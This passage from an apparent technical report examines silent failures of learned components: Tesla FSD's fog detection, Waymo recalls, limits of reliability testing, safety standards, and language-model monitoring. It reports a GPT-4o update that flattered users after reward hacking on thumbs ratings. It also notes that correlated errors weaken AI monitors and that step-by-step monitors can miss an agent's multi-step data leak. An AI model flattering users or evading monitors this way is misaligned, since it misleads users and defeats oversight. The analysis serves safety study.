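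The human fallback can fail silently too, because a sleeping driver has no effect on the car's behaviour until it needs help. Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that the driver is paying attention, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate if the lighting is poor or sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they have not confirmed that it was active at impact.

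### Slowing down instead of switching off

In poor visibility, a car is safe from stationary obstacles only if it can stop within the distance it can see. The speed limit from Perception Simplex therefore applies, with the visible distance replacing the distance at which detection is certain. If fog cuts visibility to 50 m, a car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² must stay below about 22 m/s, or 78 km/h. At that speed, it covers 11 m while reacting and 39 m while braking.

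| Visible distance | Reacts in 0.5 s, brakes at 6 m/s² | Reacts in 0.5 s, brakes at 3 m/s² (slippery road) | Reacts in 1.5 s, brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 83 km/h | 96 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 57 km/h | 62 km/h |
| 25 m | 52 km/h | 39 km/h | 38 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 23 km/h | 19 km/h |

A car travelling only slightly too fast for the visibility can still hit an obstacle hard. At 25 m/s in 50 m visibility, it is 15% too fast and reaches the obstacle at about 13 m/s (48 km/h). Switching the system off at that speed would be worse. If the driver needed 4.5 seconds to take over, the car would travel more than 110 m, over twice the visible distance, with nobody in control. It is better for the system to slow the car to a speed that suits the conditions and then, if necessary, ask the driver to take over.

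The visible distance here must be the distance at which the detector reliably finds obstacles, which may be much shorter than the distance at which a person can see a shape in the fog. On a narrow lane with an oncoming car, each vehicle must stop within half the visible distance, so the maximum safe speed at 50 m visibility is only 52 km/h.

A car that enters a sudden fog bank may be above the limit until it has slowed down. If visibility is 50 m and the car enters at 30 m/s, it needs about 36 m to get down to the limit when braking at 6 m/s², but about 108 m at 2 m/s². Gentler braking is easier on the traffic behind, but the car is unable to stop in time for three times the distance. Weather reports or warnings from vehicles ahead can avoid this trade-off by letting the car slow down before it reaches the fog.

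### Matching the response to the evidence

Mild responses can be used on weaker evidence than drastic ones because they do less harm themselves. Suppose an unhandled failure causes 10,000 units of harm. Slowing down causes 1 unit and prevents half of the harm from the failure. Stopping in a live lane causes 100, because a vehicle behind might collide with the stopped one, and prevents all of it. If a share q of alarms is true, slowing prevents a net 5,000q − 1 units of harm per alarm on average, and stopping prevents 10,000q − 100. Stopping is better only when more than about 2% of alarms are true.

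In the earlier example of a monitor that caught 95% of rare errors and flagged 1% of correct decisions, fewer than 1% of alarms were true. With the values assumed here, slowing at each alarm would gain about 46 units on average compared with ignoring it, while stopping would lose about 6. These values are invented, and a different estimate of the danger of stopping would change the threshold. But when errors are rare, a system that can respond only with an emergency stop will often do more harm than good.

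Repeated switching is another problem. Suppose visibility stays near 50 m, the car takes a reading every second, and the readings vary randomly by about 5 m. With a single threshold at 50 m, the car would change modes about 30 times a minute. Engineers can avoid this with two thresholds, as in Simplex designs. If the car slows down when a reading falls below 50 m and speeds up again only when one exceeds 70 m, random variation alone would make it speed up about once in nine hours. However, the car would also stay slow if visibility improved to 60 m. Repeated switching between car and driver is more dangerous than repeated changes of speed, because the driver has to take control again each time.

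Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore warnings. If a monitor catches 95% of failures but drivers act on only half of its alerts, fewer than half of the failures get a response. A test of the monitor alone would not show this loss. Designers can make alerts less intrusive so that people don't ignore them or switch them off, but less intrusive alerts are easier to miss. Having the car slow itself avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on the driver trusting the alert.

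### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

In Tesla's FSD, the driver is the fallback, and a warning is supposed to prompt them to take over. The defect alleged in NHTSA's investigation is that FSD's degradation detection system fails, in reduced visibility, to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. According to NHTSA, Tesla developed the detection system when it began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021.

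The only fatal crash among the nine under investigation happened on 28 November 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona. Tesla reported the crash seven months later, in June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024, initially covering four crashes.

In 2024, NHTSA described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In its March 2026 documents, the agency instead described a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. An update that made the car slow down in fog without telling the driver might have resolved the first complaint but would not resolve the second.

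In the crashes already described, the alert was missing or came at the last moment. NHTSA found other crashes in similar conditions among Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The learned component and the system meant to reveal its weakness therefore failed together. A late alert is of little use because a car travelling at 25 m/s covers 25 m in the last second before impact, less than half its braking distance.

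Tesla estimated only that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents, not that it would have prevented three crashes. The update would apparently not have changed the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it said it would examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for the figures that a time budget requires. For each condition that leads FSD to hand over, the agency wants to know how long the system takes

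- to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view,
- to decide, after recognising it, whether to stay engaged,
- to alert the driver after the first detection, and
- to disengage after the alert.

NHTSA also asks whether the car slows, brakes or steers before it disengages, and how long before each crash the last visibility alert came. Short intervals would show that drivers had little chance to react, while long ones would suggest that the alerts were timely but ineffective.

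Other requests concern the balance between missed failures and false alarms. NHTSA wants the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of a function that Tesla calls "Vision Failsafe", enough to calculate coverage and false-alarm rates. It asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce needless braking related to poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to avoid annoying drivers with false alarms, but the letter does not give the reason.

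Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has given two reasons for using cameras alone. In a post quoted by Jalopnik, he claimed that cameras had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that it added more error than information. He also argued that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be enough. Even if the first claim is true on average, removing radar could make the car less safe. A sensor that slightly worsens the combined picture in clear weather may be the only one that works in glare or dust, and engineers could use it as a separate check without merging its data into the main picture. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because careful drivers slow down when they cannot see. A camera-only car could do the same, but it would first have to detect that its view was poor.

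Public statements may have affected how ready drivers were to intervene. NHTSA's letter cites a post in which Musk answered a complaint about fog, rain and direct sunlight by claiming that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and another in which Tesla claimed that FSD can drive in whiteouts. A driver who believes these claims has less reason to watch closely when visibility drops. NHTSA asks whether the statements match the system's intended design and its demonstrated performance in testing or use.

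One document Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for all related material. The title is suggestive but does not establish what Tesla's engineers had concluded.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. An October 2026 chronology in Digital Trends lists neither outcome, so the defect remains an allegation.

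### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis have cameras, radar and lidar, and there is no driver to warn. The company recalled them several times in 2026, mostly because the cars failed to interpret a scene correctly or to respond to it strongly enough. Using several kinds of sensors helps a car see through glare but does little to help it interpret a row of cones.

The first of these recalls followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable but continued at reduced speed. This response was too weak because a car that drives slowly into deep water can still lose control. Slowing down is right in fog, where it restores the car's ability to stop in time. A graded response therefore has to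 suit the type of hazard as well as the strength of the evidence.

Waymo changed the operating domain the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. When Waymo filed its report in May, it was still developing the final remedy.

The next recall concerned freeway construction zones, and a review of events across the fleet revealed a pattern. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. A company committee began reviewing them on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes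 with active construction. Waymo attributes the events to a failure to recognise the construction zone, too much priority for avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second would be a planning failure, which better sensors would not correct.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, began updating the software on 16 June, and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. With the new software, a car slows down when it detects a possible construction zone, not only a confirmed one. Waymo also expanded remote assistance for cars that enter construction zones.

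These changes did not end the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the US. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and was still working on a remedy. The new incidents may differ in detail from those in spring, but they show that an update can reach every car without fixing the underlying weakness.

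Waymo filed a second recall the same day, after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo completed the update for that recall on 6 November. The car may have treated the directions as cancelled once it could no longer see the officer, which would be much the same mistake as a detector dropping a pedestrian in glare, but the press accounts do not describe exactly what the software did.

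Narrowing the operating domain is a blunt response, but it is more certain to prevent the failure than a software fix. If no cars use the freeway, none can enter a closed freeway lane, whatever the learned component would have done. A software fix may not work, and only further driving will show whether it does. The Straits Times reports a similar doubt about a late-2025 update meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing lights, since most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update. The drawback of the restriction is that it rules out every freeway trip, including the great majority that would have been safe.

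Tesla could apply the same measure to some of its problem conditions. Software can use the time, the place and the direction of the road to calculate when a car will face a low sun, and it could then cap the speed or refuse to engage FSD. Forecasts give some warning of fog. A cloud of dust from a lorry is much harder to predict, so the car would still have to detect it in time.

Narrowing the domain after incidents also depends on finding those incidents. Waymo owns every car in its fleet and could connect incidents in Phoenix within days, although it acted on the construction zones only after several had occurred. Limits in Tesla's data and labelling make it harder to tell which conditions are dangerous enough to exclude.

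## What testing and standards can establish

Before releasing an update such as Waymo's for construction zones, engineers want to know how often the new version will fail. They can estimate this directly by testing it for a long time and counting the failures. If none occurs, the length of the test limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but that limit is far above the rates that safety-critical systems need. The evidence is weaker still when developers keep retraining the component or overlook its errors.

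### How much a failure-free test proves

If a component fails each trial independently with probability p, the probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. When p is 3/n, this is about 5%. A component with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

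| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed | Time on one machine running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 hours | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test needs more than 470 million hours instead of 300 million. A component that just meets the requirement, with a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁸ per hour, would get through 300 million hours without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true rate nearly 60 times lower.

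Such low rates are reasonable for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if one critical system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the total risk is higher.

Testing several copies of a system at once can still take far too long when the allowed failure rate is very low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. With ten copies running in parallel, the first failure would take more than 100,000 years on average. Faster-than-real-time testing works only for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers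 need a tenth of a second for each, the same test takes 1.3 years. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

Carmakers can gather hours much faster. A million cars that each use a function for an hour a day reach 300 million hours in 300 days. But these hours come after release, when the public already bears the risk. Bloomfield and colleagues quote an estimate that autonomous cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Existing test fleets would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

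The trials must also resemble real use. When Bloomfield and colleagues tested their automated golf cart in a laboratory, they used a panel printed with a picture of a car, which the detector often labelled as a bed. Their fully virtual tests had not revealed this problem, and more hours in the same simulator probably would not have either.

### Past fixes and good methods as evidence

Engineers have tried to shorten the test by extrapolating from the faults they have already removed. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input dropped from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs,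 finding the last fault would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testing finds the most frequent faults first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini present on a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

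Littlewood and Strigini also argue that a rational observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without failing. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after a test of only a thousand must have expected about a million before the test began.

A good development method could in principle justify such an expectation. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n attempts, Littlewood and Strigini, again assuming no prior opinion, put the probability that it will succeed next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). CUBICS uses the same kind of estimate for success rates. After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. The same would hold for a detector that developers have successfully retrained ten times, and they would first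 have to establish that all ten versions were reliable enough.

### What retraining does to the evidence

When programmers fix a fault, they can introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount, and that only a long run without failures seems able to give confidence in a fix. Their paper is about conventional software, but the argument applies more strongly to retraining, which can change a network's response to any input.

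Suppose a fleet gathers 10 million hours a month and the developers retrain the detector every month. Each version accumulates at most 10 million hours. Even after ten years without a failure, the upper bound on any one version's failure rate is still at least 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 30 times higher than 10⁻⁸.

Hours accumulated on the old version still have some value as evidence, because the retrained version usually behaves much like it. But engineers have to be very sure that it does. Suppose they have established a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour for the old version and think there is a 1% chance that retraining has introduced a failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours. The expected failure rate for the new version is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, eleven times the old one. Retraining can also change the monitor's coverage, so engineers have to renew the evidence for the component and monitor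 together.

Rerunning old tests in a simulator takes few resources, but the results can be misleading. In the simulator used by Bloomfield and colleagues, timing varied from run to run, so a test could give a different result after a software change even if the change wasn't the cause.

### Failures that nobody counts

The bound of 3/n assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they recognise only a share d, a test without any recognised failure gives a bound of

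3/(dn)

If a test detects 10% of failures (d = 0.1), 300 million hours with no observed failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. If d is unknown, the test cannot bound the failure rate.

A program crash is easy to count, but a failure to detect a pedestrian can go unnoticed if the pedestrian steps back onto the pavement. A low number of recorded failures can therefore mean either that the system is safe or that nobody noticed when it failed. NHTSA's concern about under-reporting in Tesla's data is a practical example of this problem. Butler and Finelli observe that testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, so testing an input often takes much longer than running it in real time.

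### A second channel that may be perfect

A suitable design can reduce what testing has to show. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops an argument that grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time the reactor needs shutting down. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

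Littlewood and Rushby call a channel *perfect* if it will never fail in a critical way, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the first channel fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the second channel is not perfect. The system can fail only if the first channel fails and the second is imperfect. Taking the worst case, they assume that an imperfect second channel fails every time the first one does. This gives

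P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵.

Ordinary channels tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so multiplying their two failure probabilities would be wrong. But whether the second channel is perfect, meaning free of faults, does not depend on the input, so a failure of the first channel on a difficult input does not change the probability that the second is imperfect.

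Engineers would need 300,000 demands without a failure to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand by testing the whole system, but only 3,000 to show 10⁻³ for the first channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible down to about 10⁻⁴, if the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real operation and testers can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

This is especially useful when the first channel is a learned component. Retraining it leaves p_B unchanged if the second channel is separate, so engineers need to repeat only the 3,000 trials. But the second channel has to be simple. Nobody can plausibly claim a neural network is free of faults, so with a learned monitor p_B is close to 1 and the bound is hardly better than p_A. The 32-line monitor for certified control and, within its stated limits, the geometric obstacle check in Perception Simplex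 are better candidates.

The bound covers only failures to act. A second channel that can trigger a shutdown by itself can also trigger one needlessly, and Littlewood and Rushby analyse that failure separately. A needless shutdown is safe for a reactor, but needless braking on a motorway can cause a crash.

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure p_B. Engineers can count how often the first channel fails, but there is only one second channel, and it either contains a fault or does not. A value of 10⁻² means that assessors, after testing and analysis, are 99% confident that it contains none. If another assessor prefers 10⁻¹, the bound becomes ten times weaker, and no feasible test will resolve the disagreement.

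The assessors' beliefs about the two channels may also be linked. Suppose they think it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements well or badly. If the developers understood them well, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002. If they understood them badly, p_A is 0.0018 and p_B is 0.018. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the products is 1.64 × 10⁻⁵, so multiplying the averages, which gives 10⁻⁵, understates the bound. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues accept that such beliefs will not be independent and extend the method to a "quasi-perfect" second channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

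Mathematical proof can support a low value of p_B, but it shows only that the channel matches its specification. A checker could find every solid obstacle above a certain height and still let a car drive into a flooded road if its specification didn't count deep water as an obstacle. Littlewood and Rushby therefore distinguish a perfect channel from one with a valid proof of correctness.

Littlewood and Rushby add a term C to the bound to allow for misunderstood requirements and other causes that affect both channels. They suggest setting C to 10⁻⁵, a limit that British assessors of civil nuclear systems use for claims about common-cause faults. In the example, the total becomes about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and improving either channel can never bring it below 10⁻⁵. Even this value may be optimistic for a car whose detector and checker use the same lidar. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330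 accident in which a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data had no diverse backup. They take it as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

### What the standards require

Safety standards combine tests with requirements on design and development. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but describes demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way as very difficult. The standards most relevant to learned components in cars and aircraft address different parts of the problem.

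ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. At ASIL D, its strictest level, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. Faults that could cause harm on their own and have no protection may account for at most 1% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware, and latent faults for at most 10% of the remainder. The limit on latent faults covers an unnoticed failure of a monitor's processor. Engineers calculate these figures from the known failure rates of parts, so they do not need to drive for 300 million hours to demonstrate them. For software, the standard prescribes development methods and tests but no failure rate.

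ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by the limits of a design rather than a fault, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from a camera and a network that both work as designed. The standard requires engineers to search for such triggering conditions and reduce the risk, for example by adding a sensor, restricting when the function may operate or handing control to the driver. They must also argue that the risk from unidentified conditions is acceptable, and keep looking for such conditions after release. Much of the evidence about unidentified conditions has to come from driving and testing, so the limits of testing apply here too.

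**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the quality of its data, and architectural measures such as monitors and redundancy. Developers have to combine the evidence in an assurance argument, which can be no stronger than that evidence, and continue to monitor safety in operation. This makes it the closest of the road-vehicle documents to the problem of silent and gradual failure.

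ASTM F3269, revised in 2021, describes runtime assurance for aircraft, using the same basic arrangement as Simplex. Most of the safety evidence must then cover the monitor and fallback. This suits a learned flight controller, because instruments can measure speed, height and attitude, but it helps less with a learned runway detector.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued non-binding guidance on machine learning, including a concept paper in 2024. Dario and colleagues quote its definition of the operating domain as the conditions under which an AI component "is specifically designed to function as intended". They report that EASA also emphasises the need to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Their landing experiment showed that having a monitor for such inputs is weak evidence of safety unless developers also measure how many of the component's errors it catches.

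The National Academies also point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires a safety case supporting each claim with evidence and reasoning. This makes weak assumptions easier to find. But following all these documents would not show that a neural network misses a pedestrian less than once in 100 million hours.

### What the National Academies consider unproven

In their report on machine learning in safety-critical systems, which describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, the National Academies compare 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The comparison is loose, since a misclassified photograph is not the same as a dangerous failure. But even if only one classification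 error in a thousand were dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors would still be 30,000 times the baseline.

Part of the gap reflects different expectations. George Pappas, who chaired the committee behind the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, remarks in the report that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97%. The committee expects systems to reach the required rates by building fault detection, extra sensors and measures of uncertainty that are reliable for each input around the learned component.

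It also calls for a separate team to collect its own test data and verify the component in each scenario, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. Checking each scenario separately multiplies the number of trials needed. Engineers need 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the average failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and 15 million to show the same for each of 500 scenarios.

The National Academies also want every learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. Such a detector is hard to test because once engineers have collected examples of an unfamiliar object, they will usually want to train the component on them, which makes the object familiar. They can hold some examples back for testing, but the result is valid only if those examples represent the novelties the system will meet later, and nobody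 can check that before deployment. Detectors that determine whether a system has left its operating domain depend on a similar assumption, though independent teams can make it more credible by collecting separate test data.

The committee finds that current learned components cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. Formal methods can certify resistance to only narrow classes of deliberate image manipulation, and they do not scale to large networks. The best accuracy on one established benchmark of such attacks has not risen much above 70%. Foundation models, the very large models that developers adapt to many tasks, also fall short of safety standards, and their size makes it almost impossible to trace an error to its cause.

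The committee addresses an open world, where new objects keep appearing, with an "outer loop" in which developers detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain the component. This makes sense for a pedestrian detector that was not trained on a new type of scooter. But each retraining produces a version with little operating history, which weakens the statistical evidence. The committee does not resolve this conflict. Developers can ease it by grouping changes into fewer releases, although this leaves known weaknesses in use for longer. Where a simple, separately verified monitor is possible, they can also keep it unchanged while they retrain the component.

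The National Academies recommend that an independent body analyse incidents and near misses involving deployed systems, and that manufacturers be required to upgrade those systems to remove the causes. They do not advocate broad public trust in safety-critical systems with learned components.

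## Language models and agents as components that fail silently

Language models generate text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their wrong answers usually read as fluently as their right ones. Developers also connect these models to tools that run commands and change files, and the resulting agents can do damage directly. Monitors, fallbacks and redundant channels can also help with these systems, but engineers lack several things they rely on in cars and aircraft.

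### Open-ended outputs and irreversible actions

A road-sign classifier picks one label from a list, so a tester can compare that label with the correct one. A request for advice about a family quarrel has many acceptable replies, and nobody has a specification precise enough for a program to check them. Two good replies rarely match word for word, so a voter cannot just count identical outputs. Some tasks are easier to check, such as writing code, which has to compile and pass its tests.

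An agent can issue a command that is valid and permitted but still disastrous. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks after a database whose backup volume is nearly full. The agent misreads a directory named "active" as holding backups still in progress and deletes its contents, which are the database's only active restore points. Checks on syntax and access let the command through because it is well formed and the agent has permission to run it. The database keeps running, and the loss may stay hidden until a disk fails.

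The recoverable region from Simplex designs is also useful for monitoring agents. The system stays inside the region if an agent deletes a file that has a copy elsewhere, because someone can restore the file, but leaves it if the agent deletes the only restore points. A monitor therefore has to check an irreversible command before it runs, but can review a reversible one afterwards.

Harm can also come from a sequence of steps that each look acceptable. Suppose an agent investigating a software fault is allowed to read customer records, compress files and attach files to a public bug report. If it does all three with the same data, it publishes the records. A monitor that examines one step at a time would miss this. Long tasks also cause more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and its mistakes are independent, 63% of harmless tasks with 1,000 steps will trigger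 at least one false alarm.

### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three infrastructure faults made its Claude language models' answers worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing.

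A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question. The remaining fault emerged when engineers removed a workaround in August. They had added it in December 2024 because the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they believed they had since fixed the cause. Removing it exposed an error in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The error appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could change when someone switched on debugging tools.

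Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks and tries changes on small groups first. The evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

The user complaints that revealed the problem began in early August but looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only when they became more frequent and persistent late in the month. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and deployed a mitigation for each. It corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes.

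A fault that affects few requests barely changes the overall average. Suppose reviewers rate 10% of correctly routed answers and 30% of misrouted ones as poor. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises only to 10.16%. CUSUM with a threshold of ln(100,000) would then need about 800,000 rated answers to detect the change, compared with about 2,200 if 16% were misrouted. If engineers looked separately at misrouted requests on the affected servers, about 75 rated answers would be enough, but they would have to think of sorting the answers that way. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

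### A GPT-4o update that flattered its users

A retrained model can get worse much faster. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

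The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because its measures included the same kind of thumbs ratings that the training had rewarded, so if users enjoy flattery, it improves both the reward and the test result.

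After the launch, OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

| Fault | Start | Remedy | Time to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
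| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Corrected routing from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September | 30 to 42 days |
| Claude: nonsensical tokens | 25 August 2025 | Rollback on 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude: dropped tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | About 10 and 18 days |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | Rollback from 28 April | 4 to 5 days |

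Rollback is a strong fallback because engineers can do it before they understand the fault. OpenAI, for example, restored the old version while it was still investigating. But a rollback cannot undo the effects of advice people have already followed or commands an agent has already run.

### How often models make the same mistake

A second language model could check the first if it tended to be right where the first was wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if wrong answers were picked at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Comparing two models' answers on Helm would therefore expose only about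 40% of the errors they both made, rather than the 67% expected if their wrong answers were random.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself.

Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

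κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. In their version, agreement also takes account of the probabilities that each model gives to the options. To take a simpler case with one answer per question, two independent models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions would agree about 81.3% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.46.

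The researchers compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that κ rose with capability. Harder questions explained little of the rise. Judges also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, so it is weaker evidence about long answers or agents' actions.

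Recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to judge which of two answers was better. For n judges whose errors had an average correlation of ρ, they calculated the equivalent number of independent judges as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The table gives results for 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
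|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

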